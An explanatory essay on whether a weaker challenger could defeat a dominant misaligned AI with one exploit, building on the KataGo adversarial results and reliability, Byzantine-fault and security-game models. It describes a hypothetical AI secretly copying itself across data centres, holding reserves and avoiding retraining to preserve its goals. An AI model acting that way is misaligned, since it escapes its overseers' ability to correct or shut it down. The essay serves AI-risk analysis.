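# Whether a single exploit could decide a contest against a redundant, adaptive AI

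## What the question is and why games may mislead

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2023) reports that a computer program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human professional. The program that beat KataGo loses to amateurs. Would a flaw like KataGo's defeat an AI that already dominated the world?

People who study the risks of AI ask this because one of their main worries is a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and grows too capable for anyone to correct. The weak Go program beat KataGo with an exploit, a way of making a system fail through a specific flaw without being stronger than it overall. It lured KataGo into building a large circular group of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the whole group, because KataGo did not see that the group was in danger. If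 every powerful AI has such flaws, humans, or a weaker AI on their side, could perhaps beat a misaligned one without first matching its overall ability. But KataGo's losses were final largely because of the rules of Go, which have little to do with its blind spot.

### The two sides

The dominant AI is the misaligned system assumed to hold most of the power in the contest. All its copies count as one party. The challenger is the weaker side trying to defeat it, which could be another AI, humans, or both.

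*Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI* sketches how such a contest might begin. A large language model, "LLM-X", working in a fully automated research loop, concludes that complying with its task no longer serves its interest. It secretly sends copies of itself out over the internet, and soon after the developers notice, commentators are talking of a war against a rogue network of LLM-X agents. The dominant AI is such a network after it has won most of the early rounds. It might have tens of thousands of copies running in data centres on several continents, under different owners' names. If one site lost power, the work would move to another. The network would also have spare chips and complete offline copies of its software. Some of the running copies would only read the records of failures elsewhere, work out the causes and test repairs. Nobody has built such a system,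 and an AI confined to one building with no backups would be a far easier opponent.

The spread of copies and sites gives the dominant AI redundancy, meaning it has more copies, sites or methods than it needs and can keep working if it loses some. The idle chips and offline drives are reserves, which it holds back to replace what it loses.

Counting copies can overstate the protection, though, because copies of one program have the same blind spots. A shared flaw is a flaw present in many copies, so one exploit can make them all fail (engineers call this common-mode failure). Even programs built by different teams can have a shared flaw. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, gave three other Go programs the kind of position in which KataGo loses its circular group, and all of them misjudged it as badly as KataGo did. Programs that are not alike can also fail together if they have a shared dependency,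 which is one component that many others rely on, such as a login system or a power supply. For example, a thousand different programs will all stop if they draw power from one substation and it fails.

### Why one mistake can end a match

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession, and the score at that point stands. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes an early exploit that depended on this rule. The weak program secured one corner, let KataGo spread over the rest of the board, placed a few stones in KataGo's territory and passed. KataGo passed too, and the computer scoring rules gave the weak program the win. Had play gone on, KataGo would very likely have kept almost the whole board. Open conflict, by contrast, continues until one side gives up or can no longer fight, so a challenger that is ahead for an hour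 has not yet won. It needs a decisive strike, one after which the target can no longer recover enough to win.

Go also gives a player who loses a large group no extra stones to make up for it. The player still places only one per turn, on a board that is filling up. In open conflict, a side that suffers losses can draw on reserves, build or buy replacements, or seize them from others. How much this helps depends on what it lost. A spare server can take over within minutes, while an advanced chip factory takes years to rebuild.

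Go may also mislead because it is played on a single board, where KataGo cannot make up for a lost group by winning somewhere else. A dominant AI with many sites could lose one in a disaster and may still have the others. This protection shrinks if every site runs the same system. A thousand copies of KataGo, each in its own game, would be open to the same exploit, and a challenger could beat them all if it reached every copy before anyone changed the program.

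A match leaves no time for recovery, because KataGo may not stop the game, retrain, or hand over to another copy. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until a move or two before it lost the circular group, long after it could have saved the stones. Retraining can begin after the match. Wu reported that KataGo's public training run had begun to start a few tenths of a percent of its practice games from positions with the dangerous pattern already on the board, and that in the two months since, its evaluation of many such positions had changed dramatically. Those two months come too late to affect a match, but in open conflict they are part of the recovery time, which runs from a successful strike until the target has fixed the flaw and restored what it lost.

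A commenter under *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* noted that a trick stops working on human experts once they have lost to it or heard about it from others, while a trick that beats a Go program keeps working. The dominant AI described above resembles the human expert, because some of its copies exist to study its failures.

Having time to repair a flaw does not guarantee a repair, however. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* found that the core weakness survived in versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack. A misaligned AI may also avoid retraining because a new version might not share its goals. To preserve them, an early misaligned AI would have to solve, in secret, the same alignment problem that its makers failed to solve. The LLM-X scenario can occur only if LLM-X has judged it too risky to design its own successor. Such an AI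 could freely patch the software around itself and still hesitate to retrain the network that contains the flaw.

The dominant AI also loses some protection outside the game. Go players alternate, so KataGo could always reply to each hostile move, even if it wasted most of its replies. A challenger in open conflict doesn't have to take turns and can strike many sites at once.

### Four claims inside one

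The statement that a powerful AI could lose to a single exploit contains four claims: a flaw exists, a challenger can find it, using it does damage, and the damage is decisive. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

The best-supported claim is that flaws exist. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers at the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no machine-learning system solving a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Neither statement settles whether a system far more general than any attacked so far would have such flaws, and the FAR.AI researchers allowed that general, human-level systems might be naturally robust.

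The challenger must also find a flaw, which was easier in Go than it would be against a dominant AI. Gleave and colleagues could show KataGo any position and see how it would move. They trained their program against frozen versions of KataGo, and it took about 500 million training steps before it began to beat a strongly superhuman version reliably. A dominant AI has strong reason to deny the challenger this kind of access. The challenger might instead get hold of an older version or a close relative, which would help somewhat, since the program trained against KataGo also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. *More thoughts on the human AGI war* proposes avoiding the search by building exploitable weaknesses into the future opponent while humans still control its design. The plan works only if those weaknesses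 survive the AI's inspection of itself, which seems unlikely if the AI routinely studies its own failures.

A flaw that the challenger has found may still do little damage. Adding invisible noise to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it, but the harm depends on how the label is used. The passing trick in Go worked only under computer scoring. Two humans at the end of the same game would have agreed that KataGo had won, despite its premature pass.

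In Go, losing the great circular group is nearly the same as losing the game, which makes it hard to see the step from damage to decisive damage. The FAR.AI researchers distinguished between the two. They would call the problem of exploits solved even if attackers could temporarily divert most of an AI's resources, so long as no permanent harm followed and the attackers eventually ran out of exploits. On that definition, they gave a 20% chance that someone solves the problem before transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as industrialisation did), a 45% chance that someone solves it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever does. These are subjective guesses from March 2023 about harm from exploited AI systems in general, so the 35% does not estimate a challenger's chances against a dominant AI.

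Some invented numbers show how much rests on the last step. Write the chance that one exploit wins the contest as

P(win) = P(flaw) × P(found, given a flaw) × P(damage, given found) × P(decisive, given damage).

An estimate of 90% for each of the first three factors gives a 73% chance of a damaging strike. The challenger then wins about 36% of the time if half of damaging strikes are decisive, but less than 4% of the time if only one in twenty is. More successes against Go programs would raise the estimates for the early factors, but not for the last one, the chance that a damaging strike is decisive.

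### The argument from attack surface and the argument from redundancy

The attack surface of a system is all the points at which an opponent can act on it. A Go board's is tiny, with 361 intersections and one legal move at a time. The FAR.AI researchers chose Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since a Go program's purpose is to withstand an opponent and its look-ahead search ought to catch blunders, but KataGo still lost. A dominant AI has a much larger attack surface because it has to rely on sensors, software, messages between its copies, suppliers, power lines, and the people it employs or deceives. The challenger may tamper with any of these and needs only one opening that leads somewhere vital, so the defender has to guard them all. If the copies share a flaw, adding more of them doesn't protect against an exploit that targets it. *There are (probably)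 no superhuman Go AIs* also raises the worrying possibility that errors are so numerous that someone can always train a new adversary with a new exploit, however many holes the defender closes.

The argument from redundancy is that the dominant AI loses only what an exploit reaches. Unless that is nearly everything, the surviving copies keep working and reserves replace the losses. The strike also reveals the flaw, so the challenger may get to use its best exploit only once. It then needs another before the dominant AI recovers, and probably another after that, against an opponent that is now on guard and hitting back with far greater resources. Even if the flaws were endless, the dominant AI could still win if it fixed each one faster than the challenger found the next. Unlike KataGo, which could lose a game through a single fatal blunder, a dominant AI can recover from blunders as long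 as enough of it survives.

Neither argument has a canonical text. The case from attack surface appears in blog posts and forum essays, such as *More thoughts on the human AGI war* and *I Am Going To Hit AI With A Hammer*, a personal blog post which observes that methods of attack are more widespread outside board games. The case from redundancy appears mostly in comment threads. The closest thing to it in a research organisation's writing is a remark in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that an exploitable AI need not pose a danger if it can improve itself enough to fix the flaw. The remark concerned an AI with good goals, but an AI with bad goals could repair itself equally well. The same researchers considered what might follow if even superintelligent systems never become robust. They imagined three outcomes, none of them a victory by a single exploit: systems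 frequently exploiting each other, a standoff like nuclear deterrence, or an agreement among AIs to leave each other's flaws alone.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a pseudonymous writer, A. Nobody, contains both arguments. In its scenario, one AI destroys another within seconds, after quietly mapping the target's processors, backups and methods of replication. Hacked robots, drones and duped humans deal with the drives that have no network connection. A. Nobody then raises the objection that a superintelligent target would have backups and distributed copies, and answers that the attacker would wait until it had access to all of them. The essay does not account for the copies the target could make in the meantime. Later, A. Nobody concedes that hidden copies might survive, and proposes a long campaign in which the attacker suppresses the remnants while it gathers power and resources.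 Only the stronger side can fight that kind of campaign, and A. Nobody insists that the attacker must be the most advanced AI, because a weaker one could not reliably eliminate a stronger one.

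## Models of how far one flaw reaches

The argument from attack surface is about how likely a system is to have a flaw somewhere, and the argument from redundancy is about how much of the system a challenger can take down by exploiting that flaw. Both can be right about the same AI, because a large system can be almost certain to have a flaw and still lose very little when a challenger exploits it. Which argument matters more depends on how heavily the system's parts rely on one another.

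### A hundred components

Suppose the dominant AI consists of 100 separate components, each with a 5% chance of having an exploitable flaw. The numbers are invented, and the flaws are independent, meaning that a flaw in one component makes a flaw in another no more likely. The chance that all 100 components are sound is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%. The chance of at least one flaw is therefore

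1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

The system almost certainly has at least one flaw for a challenger to find. But only five components have a flaw on average, so a challenger who found and exploited every flaw would expect to take down 5% of the system. The chance that more than ten components have flaws is only about 1%. Because the flaws are different from each other, a single exploit takes down only one component, which is 1% of the system.

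If one of the 100 components supports all the others, as a login system might, its 5% chance of a flaw becomes a 5% chance of losing everything. When the components were separate, that chance was 0.05^100, or about 8 × 10^-131.

The opposite extreme is 100 copies of one program that has a 5% chance of containing a flaw, so either every copy has the flaw or none does.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one flaw | Average loss if the challenger uses every flaw | Chance of losing everything |
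|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate components | 99.4% | 5% | practically zero |
| 99 components that rely on one other | 99.4% | 9.7% | 5% |
| 100 copies of one program | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The separate components and the identical copies have the same average loss, and the separate components are about twenty times as likely to contain a flaw somewhere. But a challenger with one exploit could destroy the whole system only if it were made of identical copies.

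A real system would probably have several essential components. If it needs ten, each with a 5% chance of a flaw and no backup, the chance that at least one has a flaw is 1 − 0.95^10, about 40%. Giving each an independent backup cuts this to about 2.5%, because the original and its backup must now both have flaws. Redundancy is this effective only if the backups really are independent.

*Core Collapse* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs". An attack path works only if the attacker completes every step on it, but one working path is enough for a breach. This is the attack-surface argument in mathematical form. It measures whether an attacker gets in, so a breach of a minor component counts the same as a breach of the login system. Many paths may also share a step, in which case a defender can close them all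 by securing that step.

### Failures that copies share

Reliability engineers estimate how often safety equipment, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, will fail when needed. They have long known that backups fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and one of their oldest tools to account for this is the beta-factor model.

Let each copy of a component fail with probability p, and let β be the share of those failures that hits every copy at once. A shared failure then has probability βp, and a copy fails on its own with probability (1 − β)p. All n copies can fail together through one shared failure, or through n separate failures that happen to coincide:

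P(all n copies fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

If five copies each have a 10% chance of failing and β is zero, all five fail together 1 time in 100,000. If β is 0.1, nine failures in ten are still independent, but all five fail together about 1 time in 100, which is a thousand times as often.

Adding copies soon stops helping, because n appears only in the second term. With β at 0.1, the chance of losing every copy is 1.81% for two copies, 1.07% for three, 1.0006% for five and 1% for a thousand. To get below 1%, the owner has to make each copy less likely to fail or make the copies less alike.

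For software, β can be much higher than 0.1. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) estimated it for a digital reactor shutdown system with eight identical processors that read sensor signals and decide whether to trip the reactor. For a failure of all eight, they estimated β at 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software. A worn-out part usually disables one processor, while a programming error is present in all eight.

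The system has four divisions, each with its own sensors and two processors, so the eight processors do not all receive the same data. A software failure needs a trigger as well as a defect, and a reading that triggers the defect in one division may never occur in another. Processors further along the chain, which run identical software on identical inputs, got a β of 0.568. Shorthill and colleagues point out that physical separation affects software failure only if it changes the conditions in which the software runs.

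These values are structured judgements, because little failure data exists for software of this kind. The researchers rated the system on eight features, such as diversity, testing and safety culture, and gave the most weight to those they thought mattered most. They also raised the method's maximum β from 0.3 for hardware to 0.999 for software with no diversity.

For copies of one AI model, β could be close to 1 when the flaw is in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a neural network responds to an input. Copies with identical weights respond alike to identical inputs, apart from any randomness their operator adds. If β is 0.999 and each copy has a 10% chance of failure, five copies all fail 9.99% of the time, so they protect almost no better than one.

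That figure assumes every copy encounters the trigger. The dominant AI's copies would be working on different tasks with different information, and some would be offline. This variety protects well against accidents, but a challenger would deliberately send the trigger to as many copies as it could reach. If the trigger reached 60% of the copies, it would disable 60%. The beta-factor model cannot represent this partial loss because it assumes a shared failure hits either the whole group or none of it. The same flaw in the weights could therefore do far more damage if all the copies read the same incoming messages than if they mostly worked in isolation.

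The AI as a whole also has no single β. Shorthill and colleagues use a version of the model in which each component belongs to several groups, one for each feature it shares with others, and each group has its own β. For the dominant AI, one group might be the copies on a particular power grid, another the copies that use a particular login system, and a third all the copies with the same weights. Spreading copies across continents makes the power-grid groups smaller but doesn't shrink the group that shares weights. Running several different models would shrink that group too, but it would not bring β to zero, because separately trained models share some errors, as the other Go programs did when they misjudged KataGo's losing position.

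### Agreement among copies

The beta-factor model counts copies that stop working. A challenger could do more harm by taking control of some copies and using them to mislead the rest. A corrupted copy might tell one neighbour to move money and another to leave it alone. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a story about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them send conflicting messages.

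Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them may behave in any way. Four replicas (copies that do the same job and check each other) can withstand one faulty member, and 100 can withstand 33.

A simple count gives the same number for a network in which messages may arrive late. With n replicas, the f corrupt ones may refuse to answer, so the others cannot safely wait for more than n − f answers. But the silent replicas may be honest ones with slow connections, in which case all f liars are among those that answered. That leaves n − 2f honest answers, which have to outnumber f false ones:

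n − 2f > f, so n > 3f.

If one of four replicas is compromised, the group waits for three answers, at least two of which are correct. With only three replicas, it can wait for just two answers, and if they differ, it cannot tell which is correct. Unforgeable digital signatures allow smaller groups, but only if messages arrive within a known time.

The guarantee holds only while no more than f replicas are corrupt, regardless of how they became corrupt. If 100 replicas have independent 5% chances of a flaw, the chance that more than 33 have one is below one in a billion billion. If they all run the same program, that chance is 5%, because an exploit that can corrupt one replica can corrupt 34.

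Different versions of the program would restore the protection, but the dominant AI would need at least four. If it divides 100 replicas as evenly as possible among three separately written versions, one version runs on 34 replicas, and the group can tolerate only 33 corrupted ones. With four versions, each runs on 25, and the group can still agree after a challenger has corrupted every copy of one version, provided the other three do not share the flaw.

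So voting can make a shared flaw more dangerous than the beta-factor model suggests, since the challenger needs to control only 34 of 100 replicas to stall the group or make its honest members disagree. This would hurt the dominant AI most in work that depends on a single agreed record, such as payments or updates to its own software. It would matter less for copies that already have their goals and can continue without instructions. An AI that expected such an attack could prepare its copies to work alone when agreement broke down.

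### When both sides search for flaws

The calculations so far treat the chance of a flaw as fixed, but in a conflict the challenger would search for flaws to use while the dominant AI searched for flaws to close. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how such a contest changes when both sides put in more effort. Their model concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not.

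Let N be the number of flaws in the defender's system, A the attacker's effort and D the defender's effort, with effort measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The attacker finds A flaws, or all N if its effort is large enough, which the formula writes as min{N, A}. The defender likewise finds min{N, D}, so the fraction it misses is (N − min{N, D})/N. If each side's finds are random with respect to the other's, that fraction is also the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw the attacker holds. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of zero days, E[S]:

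E[S] = min{N, A} × (N − min{N, D}) / N.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding them. At 10 units of effort each, the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender has missed 90% of them, which leaves 9 zero days. At 50 units each there are 25, the most the attacker can expect. At 90 units each the number is back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. The two sides seldom find the same flaws when both search a little, so nearly everything the attacker finds is usable, but by the time both have searched a lot, the defender has already found nearly everything the attacker finds.

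Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. When troops are few, the attacker can mass its forces against a thinly held stretch of the front, but no such stretch remains once the defender has enough soldiers to hold the whole line densely.

A dominant AI would presumably search much harder than its challenger. Suppose it puts ten times the effort into searching the same 100 flaws. The challenger's expected number of zero days then rises above one when the dominant AI has found about 11% of the flaws, peaks at 2.5 when it has found half, and falls back below one only after it has found about 89%.

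The number of zero days still leaves open how much damage they do. Suppose that exactly one of the 100 flaws is in the component that supports all the others. The chance that the challenger has found it and the dominant AI has not is

(A/N) × (1 − D/N),

as long as neither side's effort exceeds N. With equal effort this is never more than 25%, and with the dominant AI searching ten times as hard it is never more than 2.5%. The dominant AI could lower the figure further by searching its essential components first, although a challenger that knew which components were essential would search there too.

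### What the search model leaves out

Garfinkel and Dafoe make three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, nobody introduces new flaws during the contest, and each extra unit of effort yields as many flaws as the one before until none remain. In an appendix, they relax their assumptions, allowing for correlated discoveries and diminishing returns among other things, and conclude that reasonable changes leave the basic mechanism intact. The changes can still greatly affect when the defender pulls ahead.

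The assumption that finds are uncorrelated bears on an older dispute about whether defenders should look for flaws at all. Eric Rescorla doubted that they should in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005). He argued that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws defenders find, so fixing those flaws takes little away from an attacker. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) reported a rediscovery rate of 12.7% in a dataset of more than 2,600 flaws, above earlier estimates of 1% to 9%. The researchers later corrected part of that data, and Lawfare's *What You See Is What You Get* gives the revised rate for the Chrome browser as 6% to 9%, down from 10.8%.

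In the search model, the chance that the defender has also found a given one of the attacker's flaws equals the share of all flaws the defender has found. A rediscovery rate of around one in eight would therefore put the contest on the rising part of the curve, where more searching by both sides helps the attacker. This estimate is rough because fixing a flaw removes it before anyone else can find it, which lowers the measured rate, and because people who search with similar tools will overlap more than chance predicts. If AI tools increase that overlap, the defender benefits, because it will have already closed more of the flaws the attacker finds.

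Diminishing returns hurt the defender more than the attacker. Suppose each unit of effort lands on a random flaw, including those the searcher has already found. With 100 flaws and 100 units of effort per side, each side finds only about 63 flaws, and the attacker still has about 23 zero days, where the original formula gives none. Each side needs about 460 units before the expected number of zero days falls below one. That number still rises and then falls as effort increases, but a complete search is no longer possible, and the last few flaws take much more effort to find than the first few.

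The formula also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice someone still has to write a repair and install it everywhere. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* charts the results that Anthropic published from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws with AI. They include 23,019 finds, 88 published security advisories and 1,006 vulnerabilities still unpatched. Some of the drop from finds to advisories may be false alarms or duplicates, so it does not measure how often repairs fail, but human review and patching clearly lagged far behind discovery. The forum post *Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that AI will eventually favour defence, as searches become thorough enough to cover most flaws, but that 2026 and 2027 will be difficult because patches roll out slowly.

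A dominant AI might install patches much faster than today's companies do, but speed would not help with flaws it cannot repair. If it can fix only 80 of its 100 flaws, the challenger can still exploit the other 20 after both sides have found them all. Flaws in the AI's weights may be unrepairable, as the failure to train the weakness out of KataGo suggests. Weaknesses in its dealings with people may be too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) tentatively argues that many forms of AI misuse are harder and costlier to defend against than software flaws, because they interfere with complex and slow-changing social systems. A dominant AI that relied on human employees and suppliers would depend on such systems. It would have to keep monitoring corruptible employees, which takes continuing effort, because it could not patch them as it patches software.

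In some kinds of conflict more effort never begins to favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missiles fired at a ship. If the attacker fires A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors spread evenly among them, each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target, and each surviving missile has a chance Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

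Suppose a defender fires one interceptor at each missile, interceptors work 90% of the time, and every surviving missile hits. On average, one missile in ten gets through, so an attack with 10 missiles scores one hit and an attack with 1,000 scores 100. Extra interceptors do not help because the defender cannot block every route at once. A dominant AI might remove nearly all the flaws from its software and still be unable to protect the buildings that house its chips.

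The model also has only one round, in which both sides commit all their effort and then count the zero days. It therefore leaves out reinforcements and repairs between strikes. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth.

### A system that keeps growing

The assumption that matters most for a dominant AI is that nobody introduces new flaws. In the original formula, the defender pulls ahead because it is working through a fixed list of flaws. An AI that was taking over factories, writing new software and building new kinds of machine would keep adding to that list.

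Whether the defender ever catches up depends on how many flaws it adds for each one it finds. Suppose it starts with 100 flaws, finds one with each unit of effort, and adds half a flaw in the same time. After 200 units, it has found all 200 flaws that exist by then. Now suppose instead that it always has two flaws for every unit of effort it has spent searching. It never finds more than half of them, and a challenger that searches equally hard holds 50 zero days when each side has spent 100 units and 500 when each has spent 1,000, so the advantage never passes to the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise forecast that automated tools would decisively favour defence only if defenders could find a significant majority of their flaws, and find them faster than new ones appeared.

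*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies their model to organisations with weak security, also reports the view that AI will leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complicated ones. As a system becomes more complex, the number of flaws can grow faster than the number of components, because some flaws exist only in how two components interact. Doubling the components from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the possible pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900. Most pairs in a well-designed system never interact, and keeping them apart is one of the main ways engineers prevent flaws from multiplying this quickly.

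The dominant AI could also grow without adding many flaws by installing more copies of software it already runs. If it runs ten thousand identical servers, it can concentrate its search on one design and may eventually find nearly every flaw in it. But any flaw it misses is present on all ten thousand servers, so β is close to 1. If it runs four different designs instead, it has perhaps four times as many flaws to find, and the challenger is more likely to obtain one. Each flaw then reaches only about a quarter of the servers, unless the designs share the flaw or all rely on the same login system.

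## Models of repeated strikes and recovery

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has no second round. If a dominant AI survived the first strike, the outcome would depend on whether further strikes outpaced its recovery, and the challenger could lose even if every strike did great damage.

### Strikes against regrowth

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Each strike destroys 60% of whatever strength the dominant AI has left, where strength means its working chips and the power and factories that keep them running. The AI loses if it falls below 10% of its starting strength. Between strikes, what remains grows by a factor g, so g = 1 means no regrowth and g = 2 means that it doubles. After n strikes, the AI's share of its starting strength is

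0.4^n × g^(n − 1).

| Regrowth factor g | After 1 strike | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Strikes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | – | 3 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 24% | 14.4% | 8.6% | 4 |
| 2 | 40% | 32% | 25.6% | 20.5% | 8 |
| 2.5 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | no number is enough |

With g = 2.5, the AI returns to full strength before every strike, so the challenger makes no lasting progress. The number of strikes needed to win rises steeply as g approaches 2.5, reaching 35 at g = 2.4. A single strike wins only if it removes more than 90% of the AI's strength.

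All of this assumes that the same exploit keeps working. If the AI closes the flaw after the second strike, it still has 16%, 24%, 32% or 40% of its strength, so the repair saves it from this exploit in every case. Without regrowth, however, it would stay at 16%, and a challenger with other means of attack might still defeat it.

The factor g depends on how long the challenger waits between strikes. An AI that doubles in strength every 30 days grows by a factor of 2.5 in about 40 days, so a challenger that strikes less often than that makes no lasting progress. If it strikes every week, g is only 1.18, and the third strike, on day 14, takes the AI below 9%. The AI therefore has just under two weeks after the first strike to find and close the flaw. Striking more often helps the challenger because the AI regrows less between strikes and more strikes land before the repair.

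The AI might recover a fixed amount of strength from reserves between strikes, rather than growing in proportion to what remains. If the reserves add 10% of its starting strength each time, the challenger needs four strikes, as it did with g = 1.5. If they add 15%, the AI never falls below 10% of its starting strength while the reserves last. Stored chips and offline copies therefore matter most when the AI is nearly beaten and has little left to grow from.

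Contests between automatic repair programs, and the records of companies that lost their networks, give some real values for these times. The example shows only which quantities to compare.

### A game of retaking control

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), a well-known model in security research, describes a game in which an attacker and a defender repeatedly compete for control of a single resource, such as a password or an entire computer network. Either player can move at any time. Each move lowers the player's score but always gives that player control. Neither player sees the other's moves, so the defender discovers that it had lost the resource only when it next moves.

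Van Dijk and colleagues illustrate the rules with a button and a light for each player. Pressing the button takes control, and the light flashes if the other player had it. If the presser already had control, the press was a waste. Each player's payoff, averaged over a game that never ends, is

payoff = share of time in control − (cost per move × moves per unit of time).

The simplest case has both players moving at regular intervals, with the first move at a random moment. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the attacker's share of the time is

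defender's interval / (2 × attacker's interval).

Suppose the defender resets the system every day and the attacker breaks in every four days. A break-in falls, on average, halfway between two resets, so the attacker keeps control for half a day out of every four, or 12.5% of the time. If the two swapped schedules, the defender would control the system only 12.5% of the time.

The player with the lower cost per move has a large advantage: when both players choose their best intervals, the other player's payoff is zero. A defender can also drive an attacker out of the game by resetting often enough. For example, if a break-in costs the attacker as much as a day of control is worth, and the defender resets more often than every two days, the attacker gets less than a day of control from each break-in on average and does better to stop.

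This seems to favor a dominant AI, which could easily restore its software from clean copies, while the challenger might need to corrupt another employee or find another flaw for every break-in. Van Dijk and colleagues advise designers to assume that attackers will repeatedly take over the whole system, and to make resets easy enough to do often. They also warn that if resets follow a regular schedule, an attacker who learns when the last one happened can break in right after it and hold the system almost until the next. Resetting at random intervals keeps the attacker from timing break-ins this way.

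FlipIt assumes that the loser can always move again, which is the point in dispute. If a dominant AI lost control for an hour, the challenger might wipe its backups, change its keys and burn out its chips, leaving it no way to retake control. FlipIt's rules don't allow for a decisive strike, so the model cannot be used to estimate how likely one is.

Later work has mostly kept the assumption that a player who loses the resource can retake it. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) keeps it, and neither player can hold only part of the resource. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game* (2020) proposes limiting each player's moves as a future extension, which would bring the game closer to one that a player can lose permanently. *FlipDyn* (2022), which adapts the game to physical systems, warns that an attacker in control can permanently damage such a system.

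A small change to the example shows how much depends on the assumption that the AI can always reset. Suppose each break-in has a 1% chance of destroying that ability. An attacker who breaks in every four days does so 91 times a year, and the AI survives all 91 with a probability of 0.99^91, or about 40%. If it doesn't survive, it will still have been in control 87.5% of the time until the break-in that destroyed its ability to reset.

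The chance of permanent damage depends partly on how long the damage takes to do. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) divides the race into protection time, which is how long an attacker needs to succeed, and the defender's detection and reaction times. The defender is safe if it can detect the attack and react before the protection time runs out. A daily reset can also stop an attack, even one that nobody has detected. If destroying the backups takes 20 hours, a break-in at a random moment between resets leaves the attacker enough time one time in six. If it takes more than 24 hours, the attacker never has enough time.

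*FlipThem* extends the game to several resources. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes two versions, one in which the attacker must take every resource to win control and another in which any single resource is enough. If the attacker controls each of ten resources 12.5% of the time, independently of the others, it controls at least one 74% of the time and all ten less than a billionth of the time.

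A challenger could improve its odds by breaking into all ten resources at the same moment. If all ten reset together each day, it would control the whole system for half a day on average. If their daily resets fall at random times, it would control the whole system for an average of only about 2.2 hours before the first reset, or 14 minutes with a hundred resources. Staggered resets therefore protect a dominant AI well against slow sabotage, but they would not stop a command that erases every disk in five minutes.

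### When to use the only exploit

In FlipIt, an attacker can reuse the same way of breaking in indefinitely. A challenger with one exploit that expects to reveal it by using it must also decide when to strike. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) modelled that decision in *Timing of cyber conflict* for states with secret means of attacking a rival's computers.

In the model, an exploit's persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work in the next period, say a year later, if its owner leaves it alone. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work then if its owner uses it now. The owner knows today's stakes, meaning how much it would gain by striking now, and how often higher or lower stakes occur, but not when. It chooses a threshold, T, and uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach it.

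A low Threshold means frequent use for small gains. A high one saves the exploit for an important occasion, but someone may fix the flaw first. Let p be the chance that the stakes reach T in a given period, G the average gain when they do, and w the value today of a gain worth 1 in the next period. The value of the exploit, V, is then

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV,

which gives

V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)].

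Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die, so each value from 1 to 6 is equally likely. They set w at 0.9 and Stealth at half of Persistence. With a Persistence of 0.1, the owner should strike at once, whatever the stakes, since the exploit will probably be useless next year. At 0.8, the owner should wait for stakes of 3 or higher, and at 1.0, for 4 or higher. By contrast, raising Stealth from 0.1 to 0.7 while holding Persistence at 0.8 lowers the best Threshold from 3 to 1, because an owner who can probably strike again has less reason to wait.

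Stealth is a slightly misleading name, since an exploit can keep working after everyone has noticed it. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of China's halt to rare-earth exports in 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. China controlled 97% of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Axelrod and Iliev judged that China had wasted a weapon with high Persistence and low Stealth on a minor quarrel, because importers then invested in other sources. Yet the importers, who had known about the weakness for fifteen years, had still not repaired it when China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, and some foreign carmakers had to halt production.

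A dominant AI would probably react faster than that. A strike that destroyed 60% of its strength would also be impossible to miss, so the challenger's exploit would have low Stealth unless the flaw was very hard to repair. In the race against regrowth, even with g = 1, the exploit must survive two uses to deliver three strikes. If it has a 50% chance of surviving each use, the challenger gets its third strike 25% of the time, and if the chance is 10%, 1% of the time.

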